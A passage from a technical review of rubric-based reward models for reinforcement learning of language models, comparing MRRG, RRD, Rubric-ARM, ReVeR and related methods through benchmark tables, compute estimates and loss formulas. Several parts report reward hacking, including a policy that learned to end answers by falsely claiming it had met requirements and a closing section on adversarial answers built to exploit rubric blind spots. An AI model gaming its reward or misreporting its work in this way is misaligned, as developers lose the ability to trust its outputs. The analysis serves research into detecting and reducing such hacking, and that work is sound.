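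Shen and colleagues also trained two small models on 4,000 prompts, using one-pass rubrics, Chasing the Tail or their own method, RRD. With the first two, the reward rose by 10–20% and then levelled off when the rubrics stopped separating answers. With RRD's finer criteria, it kept rising, by about 150–160% for Qwen3-4B and 55–60% for Llama 3.1-8B. These percentages exaggerate the difference in quality, since each method measures progress with its own rubric and a stricter rubric leaves more room to improve. On BiGGen Bench, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 77.9 to 79.2 with one-pass rubrics and to 82.8 with RRD.

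### The MRRG training experiment

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled eight rollouts per prompt and went through the prompts three times, which took about seven hours. In every run, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B gave the verdicts. Only the method of writing the rubric changed between runs, so the design is cleaner than that of their preference tests, in which each model used its own rubrics.

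| Source of the reward | BiGGen Bench | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 57.8 | 25.6 |
| Single evaluator, no sample answer | 60.0 | 26.0 |
| Single evaluator with a sample answer | 62.0 | 28.7 |
| Chasing the Tail | 61.1 | 27.0 |
| Five roles (MRRG) | 63.7 | 32.1 |

MRRG came first on both benchmarks, improving on the untrained policy by 5.9 points on BiGGen Bench and 6.5 on HealthBench-Hard. The single evaluator with a sample answer gained 4.2 and 3.1 points, respectively, so the roles appear to have helped more on HealthBench-Hard, even though the training prompts were general.

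Fu and colleagues don't report repeated runs or error bars. Results vary with the random seed, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a spread of ±1.2 points on HealthBench over three runs of a 4B model with a summed rubric reward. If runs of MRRG and its baselines varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. MRRG's lead on HealthBench-Hard would then be two standard errors, but its lead on BiGGen Bench would be only one and could easily be luck.

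The experiment also lacks two useful baselines. One is five pooled runs of the single evaluator, which accounted for about a third of MRRG's advantage in the preference tests. The other is a reward from the same judge without a rubric. Shen and colleagues included this second baseline in a very similar experiment, with WildChat prompts, eight rollouts, GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and rubrics written by GPT-4o. Rewards based on one-pass rubrics with sample answers beat rewards based on the judge's direct preferences by 0.6 to 3.1 points, for both models on both benchmarks. This is encouraging for rubric rewards in general, given how often generated rubrics made judges worse at choosing between two answers. But on BiGGen Bench, neither reward improved Llama 3.1-8B over its score of 67.0 before this training.

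On BiGGen Bench, MRRG scored 6.8 points higher than the best baseline on multilingual tasks and 5.6 higher on safety, but 2.1 lower on planning and 1.8 lower on instruction following. The policy's safety score was 61.7 before training. All three baselines lowered it, to between 55.7 and 61.1, while MRRG raised it to 66.7. Shen and colleagues found a similar drop in safety with one-pass rubrics, from 75.9 to 71.1 for Qwen3-4B and from 70.1 to 61.0 for Llama 3.1-8B.

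The drop is probably real, since it appears in two separate studies. It would also be expected if general evaluators' criteria cover completeness and helpfulness but omit caution. MRRG has no safety role, so its improvement may come from the expert role's focus on serious risks and from the many criteria about uncertainty. RRD also avoided the drop without using roles, so finer criteria may be enough to prevent it.

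### What improved on the health benchmark

HealthBench sorts its criteria into five axes, and MRRG's lead comes almost entirely from two of them.

| Axis | Untrained policy | Single evaluator with a sample | MRRG | MRRG's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 40.6 | 43.0 | 55.1 | +12.1 |
| Instruction following | 34.0 | 35.5 | 42.0 | +6.5 |
| Context awareness | 16.9 | 19.5 | 20.5 | +1.0 |
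| Completeness | 14.9 | 19.5 | 18.7 | −0.8 |
| Accuracy | 21.5 | 25.8 | 24.3 | −1.5 |
| Mean | 25.6 | 28.7 | 32.1 | +3.4 |

The policy trained with MRRG was more accurate and complete than the untrained policy, but less so than the policy trained with a single evaluator. For medical advice, the gains in communication don't justify that loss of accuracy and completeness unless they matter a great deal to patients.

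The headline score of 32.1 is the unweighted mean of the five axes, so communication quality counts as much as accuracy. Without communication quality, MRRG's average lead would be 1.3 points. Shen and colleagues divide the points each answer earns by the points available for that conversation, then average over conversations, which gives axes with more points more influence. Fu and colleagues don't report a score calculated this way.

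The amount of rubric text on each axis gives a rough idea of how much the choice matters. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) timed training on each HealthBench axis and found that the time depended largely on the length of the criteria. An epoch (one pass through the training prompts) took about 17,000 seconds for completeness and 15,000 for accuracy, compared with 7,400 for communication and 3,800 for instruction following. Weighting the axes in proportion to these times would reduce MRRG's lead from 3.4 points to about 1.7.

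The linguist and the user, whose templates stress clear and concise answers, may have shaped the policy more than the domain expert did, but there are at least two other explanations. A 3B model can learn to write more clearly from 2,000 general prompts, but it can't learn much medicine from them. Also, MRRG's judge prompt forbids the use of external knowledge, so the expert's criteria may reward answers that only sound accurate.

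RRD's results suggest that accuracy doesn't have to decline. It improved both accuracy and completeness on HealthBench-Hard compared with one-pass rubrics, by 3.0 to 8.4 points across the two models. Its criteria often name the specific content an answer should include, which a judge can check without knowing the subject.

Fu and colleagues could find out with little extra work which roles the policy learned from. The judge already gives a verdict on every criterion, so they could plot each role's average score over training. If the linguist's score rose quickly and the expert's barely moved, the policy would be learning mostly style. Retraining without the linguist would then show whether the communication gain disappears. They ran such leave-one-out tests only for ranking pairs of answers.

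### The cost of the verdicts

Writing the rubrics is cheap. For 2,000 prompts, MRRG needs 2,000 sample answers and 10,000 calls to the generator. Checking the rollouts is much more expensive. With 25 criteria per prompt, the judge has to give

2,000 prompts × 8 rollouts × 25 criteria × 3 epochs = 1,200,000 verdicts

The total would be 720,000 verdicts with 15 criteria and 1.68 million with 35. With 25 criteria, the judge has to give about 48 verdicts a second to finish in seven hours. This is feasible because each verdict is a single word and the calls can run in parallel, but the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is about 40 times the size of the model in training.

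A single-evaluator rubric with seven criteria would need 336,000 verdicts. With as many verdicts as MRRG uses, a developer could apply the shorter rubric to 28 rollouts per prompt instead of eight. More rollouts would give a better estimate of the group's mean and fewer ties, so the published comparison somewhat favours MRRG.

The most obvious way to reduce the number of calls is to put all 25 criteria into one, which cuts the total from 1.2 million to 48,000. The judge would return a list of verdicts, and the score formula would stay the same. However, one verdict could influence the next, and near-duplicate criteria might no longer give the judge independent chances to notice a fault. With separate calls, a developer can avoid these risks and still eliminate much of the repeated reading. MRRG's judge prompt puts the criterion after the question and the answer, so software can process that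 shared beginning once and reuse the result for all 25 criteria.

Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall mark, which was the best variant Gunjal and colleagues tested. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared this with the weighted sum by training Qwen3-4B on the same medical criteria. The overall mark led to a HealthBench score of 34.9, compared with 32.1 for the sum. On separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer suits the user, the scores were 36.7 and 26.0. Both were well below the model's score of 54.1 before training, a sign of reward hacking. The overall mark helped less on science questions, where the criteria require actual derivations.

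One call per role would be a reasonable compromise, since an overall mark is less transparent. It would take 240,000 calls, keep the lists short enough to read carefully and still produce a score for each role.

A smaller judge also saves time but somewhat reduces quality. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with judges of four sizes, then graded the results with the largest, Qwen3-32B.

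| Judge used in training | Seconds per step | Score from the training judge | Score from Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 135 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 160 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 180 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 260 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Using the smallest judge nearly halved the time per step. That judge gave the resulting policy the highest score in the table, but the policy did worse when the 32B judge scored it. Part of this gap may be due to the policy exploiting the small judge's mistakes. The comparison also favours the 32B judge, because a policy trained on its scores has learned its preferences, including the mistaken ones. A different model should have scored all four policies.

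### Keeping the role scores separate

MRRG adds up the verdicts from all the roles before GRPO compares the rollouts. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish two answers with the same weighted total, whatever their individual scores. An email that fails the expert's criteria and one that fails the linguist's can therefore have the same advantage. This matters for MRRG because weights from different roles aren't comparable.

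Lan and colleagues train on one HealthBench axis at a time, changing the axis after each epoch, instead of summing scores across axes. This raised scores by 1.1 to 2.6 points, averaged over five seeds, for models from 1.7B to 14B. Each training step also took about half as long because the judge had less text to process. Qwen3-32B both supplied the reward and graded the results. For a 4B model, choosing a good order of axes raised the score further, from 0.712 to 0.746.

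They explain the benefit by showing that averaging several scores reduces their variance. In groups of 16 rollouts, the variance of the combined score was 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate axes. The calculation is right but explains little of the benefit, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the lost spread. A more likely explanation is that training on one axis prevents gains on an easy axis from hiding failures on a hard one.

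MRRG would suit this approach well because its criteria already come with a role. Lan and colleagues need a fixed set of categories because criteria differ from prompt to prompt, and a model has to sort the criteria into them when experts haven't supplied labels. With five criteria per role, five epochs of one role each would need 400,000 verdicts, a third as many as the original three epochs. However, responses tie more often on five criteria than on 25, and the policy may forget what it learned from the expert's criteria while it trains on the linguist's.

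Liu and colleagues keep all the rewards in every step but normalise each one separately. Applied to MRRG, their method would calculate five advantages for each rollout, one per role, and add them up. A final normalisation across the batch keeps the total from growing with the number of roles. The method preserves some differences that ordinary GRPO loses. For example, in a group of two rollouts where one meets neither of two requirements, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one or both. With separate normalisation, the advantage for meeting both is twice the advantage for meeting one.

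The method doesn't always preserve such differences, though. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and say that the advantages would not be zero. But the two sets of normalised rewards cancel exactly, so all three rollouts still get the same advantage.

Over five runs, separate normalisation raised the 1.5B model's accuracy at calling tools from 30.2% to 32.8%. It also did better than GRPO on most mathematics and coding tests, but all of these experiments used two or three rewards that a program could check. Role scores from a judge model are noisier, and normalising them separately gives each role about the same influence, however small its score differences are. Of the two emails to the landlord, the user's role scores the bare one 0.11 higher, and the educator's role scores the one with advice 0.57 higher. In a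 group containing only these emails, the two differences would cancel out after normalisation. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also objects that separate normalisation is a hidden form of weighting and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

Agreement between roles can also be a problem. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* points out that positively correlated rewards reinforce one another when added, even if each is normalised separately. Correcting for this should be easier with roles than with individual criteria. Five role scores have only ten pairwise correlations, and the roles stay the same for every prompt, so a developer could estimate the correlations from thousands of rollouts.

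None of this ensures that the policy learns the more difficult criteria. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems correctly and for keeping answers within a length limit, it maximised the length reward within about 100 steps while its accuracy fell. In a larger model, halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With each reward normalised separately, this raised accuracy on a hard mathematics competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

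The health results suggest a similar rule for MRRG. A rollout could earn the linguist's points only if its score from the domain expert reached a threshold, so clear writing could no longer make up for bad advice. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a less strict rule, under which a secondary reward can affect the ranking but can't lift an answer that does badly on the primary reward above one that does well. Either rule would make the expert's verdicts more important, so a developer should first remove the judge prompt's ban on external knowledge.

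## Training a reward model from multi-role rubrics

MRRG does not train a reward model, and Fu and colleagues describe it as "training-free". Even a small reinforcement learning run that uses its score needs about 1.2 million verdicts from a large judge model. A trained reward model could take less compute to run, and training could correct some of the judge's systematic mistakes.

No published reward model seems to have been trained using criteria written from the viewpoints of different roles, such as user and educator. A developer could build one by training a small generator and judge to replace the prompted ones, training a single model to predict the pooled score, or combining several trained evaluators. Most of the evidence concerns generators and judges, and it comes from rubrics written without roles.

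### Imitating a larger model's rubrics

A small model can learn to write rubrics by copying a larger one. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from preference pairs in public datasets. A language model reads the prompt, both answers and the preference label, then writes criteria that explain why one answer is better. Some criteria are hard rules, which restate explicit requirements such as a length limit, and the rest are principles, such as vivid imagery. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the label.

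Two copies of Qwen3-8B learn from the rubrics that remain. One learns to write the rubric, and the other learns to write a short rationale and pick the better answer. Both use the ordinary training loss for language models,

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + …)

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of the example text. Lowering L makes the example more likely, so the model learns to produce similar text.

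The resulting pair of models, Rubric-RM, picked the better answer 68.5% of the time on average over ten tests, though later papers report 70.1%. Without this training, Qwen3-8B scored 58.9% when prompted to do both jobs. Two prompted commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini for the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the verdicts, scored 71.3%, so training brought the small model roughly level with them. *CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar recipe but trains its judge on top of the finished generator.

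The filter removes rubrics that lead to the wrong answer, but keeps those that lead to the right one by accident. If the preferred email to the landlord happens to set a 14-day deadline, the criterion "gives the landlord 14 days" selects the right email and passes. For the science and medical prompts, existing reward models rather than people chose the better and worse answers, so Rubric-RM may have learned those models' preferences.

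A generator could be trained to imitate MRRG's pooled rubrics, and one call to it would replace the five role calls. But those calls already use less compute than the rest of MRRG, so most of the compute savings would have to come from a smaller judge.

The filter would also treat the roles unequally. Suppose the tenant prefers the bare email to the one with three sentences of advice. The pooled rubric scores the bare email 0.85 and the longer one 0.97, so the filter would discard the rubric for contradicting the label. Filtering each role's list separately would keep only the user's, because the expert's and educator's lists score the longer email higher and the other two score the emails equally. Over thousands of pairs, the generator would mostly learn from the roles that agree with the labels.

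### Training on whether the verdict is right

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a system that begins with the same kind of imitation and then adds reinforcement learning. The generator writes a rubric, the judge uses it to choose an answer, and the reward is 1 if the choice matches the preference label and 0 otherwise. A good rubric is by definition one that leads the judge to the labelled answer, so nobody has to approve it.

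Training alternates between the judge and the generator, with one held fixed while the other is trained. The judge is trained first, using one stored rubric per pair. It also receives a reward for following a set format, which requires it to address every criterion before giving a verdict.

This raised the average on the same ten tests from 70.1% to 74.8%. Training the generator before the judge lowered the average to 72.4%, and leaving out the format reward lowered it to 72.6%. Xu and colleagues conclude that a better judge gives the generator less noisy feedback. Their explanation is plausible, but about three quarters of each drop comes from one test, RewardBench 2's precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to about 25% in both cases.

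Rubric-ARM's judge compares two answers, but GRPO needs a score for each answer. Xu and colleagues therefore compare every rollout with a reference answer, which the policy generates by always choosing the most likely next token. They run each comparison with the answers in both orders, so a rollout scores 0, 0.5 or 1. With only three possible scores, a group of rollouts will contain many ties.

### Scoring each answer separately

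Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, keep the alternating training but have the judge score each answer on its own, as MRRG does. To reduce ties, they replace each yes/no verdict with the judge's confidence,

dₖ = P(yes) − P(no)

and take the weighted average of these values. If the judge is 90% sure that one email meets a criterion and 60% sure about another, they score 0.8 and 0.2, where yes/no verdicts would give both a 1.

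A preference label gives the order of two answers but no score for either. During training, the judge therefore scores both answers several times and earns a reward for each score that falls on the correct side of the other answer's average score. The generator earns a reward when its rubric ranks the pair correctly, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. A similar penalty would suit MRRG, whose pooled lists contain many near-duplicates.

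Before the reinforcement learning, both models imitate OpenRubrics rubrics and verdicts from GPT-5-mini. The average on the ten tests was 69.3% after imitation and 73.1% after reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues present this as the best result among open models of its type, but their comparison leaves out Rubric-ARM's 74.8%. Judging answers separately therefore seems to lower accuracy by a point or two, but it produces a score that GRPO can use directly.

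They also report how the confidence scores changed individual verdicts, so readers can check how much of the gain comes from breaking ties at random.

| | InfoBench, 488 pairs | IFBench, 444 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right with yes/no verdicts | 312 | 255 |
| Tied with yes/no verdicts | 140 | 115 |
| Expected right if a coin toss breaks ties | 382 | 312.5 |
| Right with confidence scores | 408 | 315 |

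On InfoBench, the confidence scores get 26 more pairs right than random guessing would, a gain of about five percentage points. On IFBench, they are barely better than random guessing. Most of the apparent improvement over yes/no verdicts comes from no longer counting ties as errors. Still, a developer could add confidence scores to MRRG without training anything, as long as the judge model's token probabilities are available.

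The paper also shows how much ties can lower prompted models' results. The two commercial models that averaged 71.3% when comparing answers side by side averaged only 42.1% when scoring them separately.

### Learning when to ignore a rubric

A judge that trusts every rubric will follow bad ones too. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, train a judge to reject rubrics that would mislead it. They first measure how strongly an untrained model favours the labelled answer:

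m = log P(labelled answer) − log P(other answer)

A positive m means the model favours the labelled answer. The model then writes 16 rubrics for the pair, and Kawabata and Sugawara measure m again with each one. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes m positive and higher than it was without a rubric, and as misleading if it makes m negative and lower than it was without a rubric. They keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair.

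In one example, a user asked for code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB in "all the cases", and people preferred the honest answer. Suppose m is −0.5 without a rubric. A rubric that demands completeness might lower m to −2, making the rubric misleading, while one that rewards admitting the limits might raise m to 1, making the rubric helpful.

The generator learns from these contrasts through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two texts more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. The judge learns through GRPO to choose the better answer and to label the rubric as helpful or misleading. In use, if the judge labels a rubric as misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

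With 5,000 preference pairs and Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics. With a weaker model, Tulu3-8B, the scores were 58.3% and 55.0%. Giving the Tulu3-8B judge trained without rubrics a set of rubrics from a 32B model raised its score to 70.4%, so a weak judge gains much more from good rubrics than from learning not to rely on its own. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the rubric-free judge, but it still led by about two points when that judge used the same amount of computation to vote several times.

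A further test mixed good and bad rubrics. When nine in ten were bad, C2 with Qwen3-8B was right about 70% of the time, while the rubric-free judge was right about 52% of the time when given the same rubrics. This gap probably overstates C2's benefit in practice, because GPT-5 chose the bad rubrics partly by how poorly they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, which made them likely to do harm on these pairs.

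A developer could apply the same measurement to each role's list in MRRG to see which roles help the judge on which kinds of question. A trained judge might then learn to ignore the linguist's criteria when the answer depends on a point of law. The measurement wouldn't reveal what a list leaves out, but a judge that falls back to judging without a rubric can at least notice problems that no role thought of.

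### Rubrics from the instruction alone

When a model writes criteria by comparing two answers, it has little reason to include requirements that both meet or both fail. If both emails ask for the full $900, comparing them doesn't show that a later email might leave that out. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore write rubrics from the instruction alone.

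In their system, ReVeR, a teacher model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) works out what the user wants and how an answer could fail, then writes hard rules and principles. It scores each answer separately and can run a short program to check things like word counts. A hard rule earns 0 or 1, a principle earns between 0 and 100, and the total is

S = hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

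An email that meets three hard rules and scores 80 and 60 on two principles gets 3 + 140/202, or 3.69. The second term is always less than 1, so the principles only affect the ranking of answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

The teacher is not given the preference labels, but Liu and Wang use them to select the training data. They keep a pair only if the teacher gave the preferred answer the higher score, which leaves 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. They then train two 4B models to imitate the teacher's rubrics and verdicts. In a second version, they also train the rubric generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding rubrics that rank labelled pairs correctly.

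On average over eleven tests, the untrained 4B model scored 57.0%, the version trained to imitate its teacher 68.1%, and the version trained with reinforcement learning 69.1%. The teacher scored 71.7% and Rubric-ARM 66.3%. ReVeR's lead over Rubric-ARM comes mainly from instruction-following tests, where running a program helps. On RewardBench 2's questions about staying on topic, ReVeR's two trained versions scored 75.3% and 69.6%, well below Rubric-ARM's 89.4%. Judging letters and advice is probably more like judging whether an answer stays on topic than like counting words.

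Reinforcement learning made ReVeR's rubrics less like those of human experts. Liu and Wang measured this with F1, which combines the share of expert criteria a rubric recovers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's. F1 fell from 46.3% to 38.1% on instruction-following prompts and from 32.1% to 27.0% on chat prompts, although accuracy on preference pairs rose slightly.

This change occurred because a rubric that gives both answers the same score receives no reward. The generator learned to write more graded principles, which break ties, and fewer hard rules. It dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy. Training on preference labels can therefore lead a generator to omit important criteria. In MRRG, the criteria most at risk would be the domain expert's warnings about rare dangers, because they seldom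 decide which of two answers people prefer.

The table below compares the four systems. The two averages come from different sets of tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| System | Size of each model | How it uses preference labels | Average, ten tests | Average, eleven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 8B | To write and filter rubrics | 70.1% | 63.9% |
| Rubric-ARM | 8B | Also as a reward for both models | 74.8% | 66.3% |
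| Rubric-ARROW | 8B | Also as a reward for both models | 73.1% | – |
| ReVeR | 4B | To filter examples, then as a reward for the generator | – | 69.1% |

Tianci Liu and Haoyu Wang coauthored the papers on all four, so these comparisons are mostly within one group. The results can also depend on the set-up. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Rubric-ARM as the reward, its strict score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, rose from 72.5% to 76.2%. When Liu and Wang used the same policy and reward model, the score fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Their policy had learned to end some answers by claiming to have met the requirements. The reward model was the same, so something else in the training must explain the difference. High accuracy on preference pairs evidently doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to train against.

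### Predicting the pooled score

A scalar reward model would learn to predict the score that MRRG would give an answer, without using a rubric. This training, called distillation, is still a proposal for multi-role rubrics, but the training losses are standard.

The pairwise loss for a prompt x, a better answer a and a worse answer b is

L = −log σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

where r is the model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the negative logarithm of the win probability in the preference model described at the start. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when a leads by 1 and 0.05 when it leads by 3.

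The alternative is regression, in which the model learns to match the rubric score S itself:

L = (r(x,a) − S(x,a))²

The bare email to the landlord scores higher under the user's role (1.00 to 0.89), while the email with advice scores higher under the expert's and educator's roles (1.00 to 0.75 and 1.00 to 0.43). Pooling the scores produces the training label "the email with advice is better", so a loss that uses only this label doesn't preserve the user's preference for the bare email.

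| Training target | What the model learns from this pair | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise label | The email with advice should score higher, by as much as possible | The size of the gap, and the user's objection |
| Soft label | The email with advice should win 60% of the time | Which roles disagreed |
| Pooled scores | 0.97 and 0.85 | Which roles disagreed |
| Five role scores | A separate score from each role for each email | Which criteria each email failed |

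Pairwise labels discard the most information about the roles' judgments. The training loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the two answers grows, so the model gets the same training signal whether the roles were unanimous or divided. If the expert and educator often outvote the user in favour of longer answers, the easiest pattern for the model to learn is that longer answers are better.

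A soft label preserves some of the disagreement. Here, two roles prefer the email with advice, one prefers the bare email and two tie, so counting each tie as half gives 3/5, or 0.6. With a target probability q, the loss becomes

L = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

where d is the gap between the two scores. For q = 0.6, this loss is smallest when d is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so the model learns a mild preference instead of an unlimited one.

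Regression keeps the size of the gap between two responses' scores, but the reward model would also have to learn how strict each rubric is. Rubrics vary in strictness, so a score of 0.85 can be poor for one prompt and excellent for another. The model doesn't need to learn this, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's group of responses. Training the model to match the difference between two scores for the same prompt avoids the problem.

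Predicting five role scores would suit MRRG best, because the developer could see when an answer scores poorly for the user's role and could change the balance between roles without retraining. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, similarly scores several named qualities before combining them. But the developer couldn't tell from an educator score of 0.43 what advice is missing, and a scalar model may learn to judge only roughly whether an email states the exact sum.

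Distillation would take about 1.5 million verdicts to score as many pairs as ReVeR's training set contains, with 25 criteria per prompt. That is more than the whole MRRG training run needs, so a scalar model would be worth training only if a developer used it for several runs. The model would also have to score answers from a policy that had changed since the original scoring, and it would have no written criteria to apply to unfamiliar answers.

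### Combining several trained evaluators

A developer could also train one evaluator per role and learn how to combine them. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with existing reward models instead of roles. It leaves these models unchanged and combines their hidden states rather than adding up their scores. A hidden state is the internal numerical representation from which a model calculates its score. Small trained networks split each hidden state into a part shared across the models and a part specific to one model, and a final network turns these parts into a single reward. The main training objective is the pairwise loss above, applied to human votes from Chatbot Arena.

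| Method | Chatbot Arena pairs | PPE human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model, unchanged | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Average of three models' scores | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| Best single model with a trained add-on | 66.8% | 61.2% |
| CSPF with three models | 68.0% | 61.7% |

CSPF beats the best unchanged model by 7.6 points on Chatbot Arena, but most of that gain comes from training on Arena votes. When the best single model has a similar trained add-on, CSPF's lead is 1.2 points on Arena and 0.5 points on PPE. Adding a fourth model made CSPF worse. Zhang and colleagues did not use CSPF to train a policy.

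Averaging did poorly, and MRRG may have the same problem. One of the three models was right on only 48.6% of the Arena pairs, and averaging gives it as much weight as the best one. MRRG also has no way to give less weight to a role that predicts preferences badly.

A much simpler learned combination would be enough for five roles. A developer could multiply each role's score difference by a coefficient, add the results and apply σ to get the probability that one answer wins. With all coefficients at 1, the email with advice has a 67% chance of beating the bare one. Raising the user's coefficient to 10 gives the bare email a 57% chance of winning. Fitting five coefficients should take far fewer human labels than training a language model, and the coefficients would show how much each role counts. Nobody seems to have tried this with MRRG.

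Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, combine their evaluators with fixed weights instead:

R = α × accuracy + β × similarity + γ × format + δ × reasoning steps − η × repetition

Similarity here means closeness to a reference answer. The four "agents" behind these signals, with names such as Data Analyzer and Quality Assessor, represent tasks rather than groups of people. Despite the title, the trained models are the policy and a value model, which learns by regression to predict the combined reward.

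Yang and colleagues trained a 0.5B policy on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, was 19.6% with ordinary GRPO and 29.9% with all four agents. The untrained model scored only 0.08%, which suggests that it mostly failed to put its answers in the required format, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. The experiment provides little evidence about open-ended tasks, because the accuracy signal depends on known answers and the chat scores hardly changed.

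### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Work to score one answer | What a developer can inspect | Preference labels needed | Main source of blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRRG | 15–35 verdicts from a prompted judge | Every criterion and verdict | None | The prompted model |
| Trained generator and judge | Usually one longer pass over the whole rubric | Criteria and the judge's explanations | Thousands of pairs | The teacher, and criteria that the labels don't reward |
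| Scalar model | One short pass | One score, or one per role | None beyond the rubric scores | Everything the rubric and its judge missed |
| Combined evaluators | One pass per evaluator, plus the combination | The coefficients, or almost nothing with hidden states | Hundreds or more, depending on the method | Gaps that all the evaluators share |

Longer rubrics can make trained rubric systems much slower. On 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, Rubric-RM took 105 seconds, Rubric-ARM 34 and Rubric-ARROW 28, although all three use a pair of 8B models. Xu and colleagues say Rubric-RM is slower because its rubrics are longer. A generator trained to copy MRRG's 25-criterion lists would lose some of the speed advantage of being small.

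For a single training run, using MRRG's score directly is simpler than any of these alternatives. Better prompting can also improve rubrics. Neither *Rubricon* nor RRD trains a generator or uses preference labels, but on HealthBench a 9B policy trained with *Rubricon*'s rubrics did 4.5% better than one trained with RRD's. For a developer who expects to run many experiments, a small judge is probably the best thing to train first, because it reduces the largest cost and leaves the criteria readable.

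The hardest problem to avoid is that a trained model copies its teacher's blind spots. When Liu and Wang filtered ReVeR's training data, they removed about 8,200 pairs on which the teacher's preference disagreed with the label. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but the smaller models could have learned something the teacher didn't know from the rest. A scalar model can copy blind spots too. Training on many examples averages out the judge's random errors, but if the judge consistently rewards answers that only sound accurate, the scalar model will learn to do the same, and it has no written criteria that would reveal the error.

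Reinforcement learning on preference labels can correct the teacher in principle, but in practice it can only reinforce criteria that the generator already writes occasionally. For the SQL request, training can't reinforce the criterion that the answer should admit that covering every case is unrealistic unless at least one sampled rubric includes it. Roles may help most here. A developer could sample each group of rubrics from MRRG's five role prompts instead of one general prompt, which would give the training a wider range of criteria. The labels would then determine which criteria are kept, so the developer would need to protect safety criteria separately, because preference pairs rarely test them.

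## Detecting and reducing reward hacking

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better answers by exploiting judge errors or blind spots. A judge error occurs when the judge model credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, such as "ask for the full $900" when the tenant's email only asks the landlord to "settle this fairly". The polite email that falsely accuses the landlord of faking the stain exploits a blind spot instead.

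Adding roles can only help with blind spots in the rubric. A linguist's criteria don't make the judge more accurate, and pooling them with the user's can even increase the reward from a judge error, because if the judge wrongly passes a vague email on the user's criterion about the money, it will probably wrongly pass it on the linguist's too.

### MRRG's hacking test

Fu and colleagues tested whether MRRG's multi-role rubrics have fewer blind spots than single-evaluator rubrics. Qwen2.5-3B wrote one rubric of each kind for each of 400 sampled prompts. For each rubric, GPT-4o wrote an answer that was meant to satisfy every criterion while being deliberately poor in ways the rubric didn't test. GPT-4o then rated the answers from 0 to 10. A more complete rubric should leave fewer ways to write a bad answer that satisfies it, so a higher rating suggests fewer blind spots. Fu and colleagues present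 the results as evidence that single-evaluator rubrics are easy to exploit.

However, the test favours multi-role rubrics. The attack prompt suggests qualities to degrade, including "peer-review soundness", teaching that avoids misconceptions, and appropriate tone. These closely match concerns in the expert, educator and linguist templates. The attacker is allowed to degrade only qualities that the rubric doesn't test, so MRRG's rubrics rule out many of the suggested attacks. An attacker without this list might choose faults that the roles don't cover, such as unfairness to the landlord.

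MRRG's rubrics are also longer, and an answer that has to satisfy 25 criteria will usually be better than one that has to satisfy seven, whatever prompt produced the criteria. The procedure doesn't check that the answers satisfy their rubrics, so some attacks may have failed.

GPT-4o was both the attacker and the only rater, and the choice of rater can change the result a lot. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics on tasks that nobody can complete as asked, much like the NASDAQ request. Each task lists the claims an answer may and may not make. For 45 of the tasks, the researchers kept one generator's rubrics, the attack answers and the judge's scores fixed, and changed only how they checked whether an attack had succeeded. The success rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the check.

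The MRRG test is also static, because GPT-4o wrote each answer without feedback from a judge. A policy in training has no access to the rubric but receives thousands of scores, so it can find judge errors that nobody would predict from reading the criteria. Fu and colleagues don't report any checks for hacking during training.

### Judge errors during training

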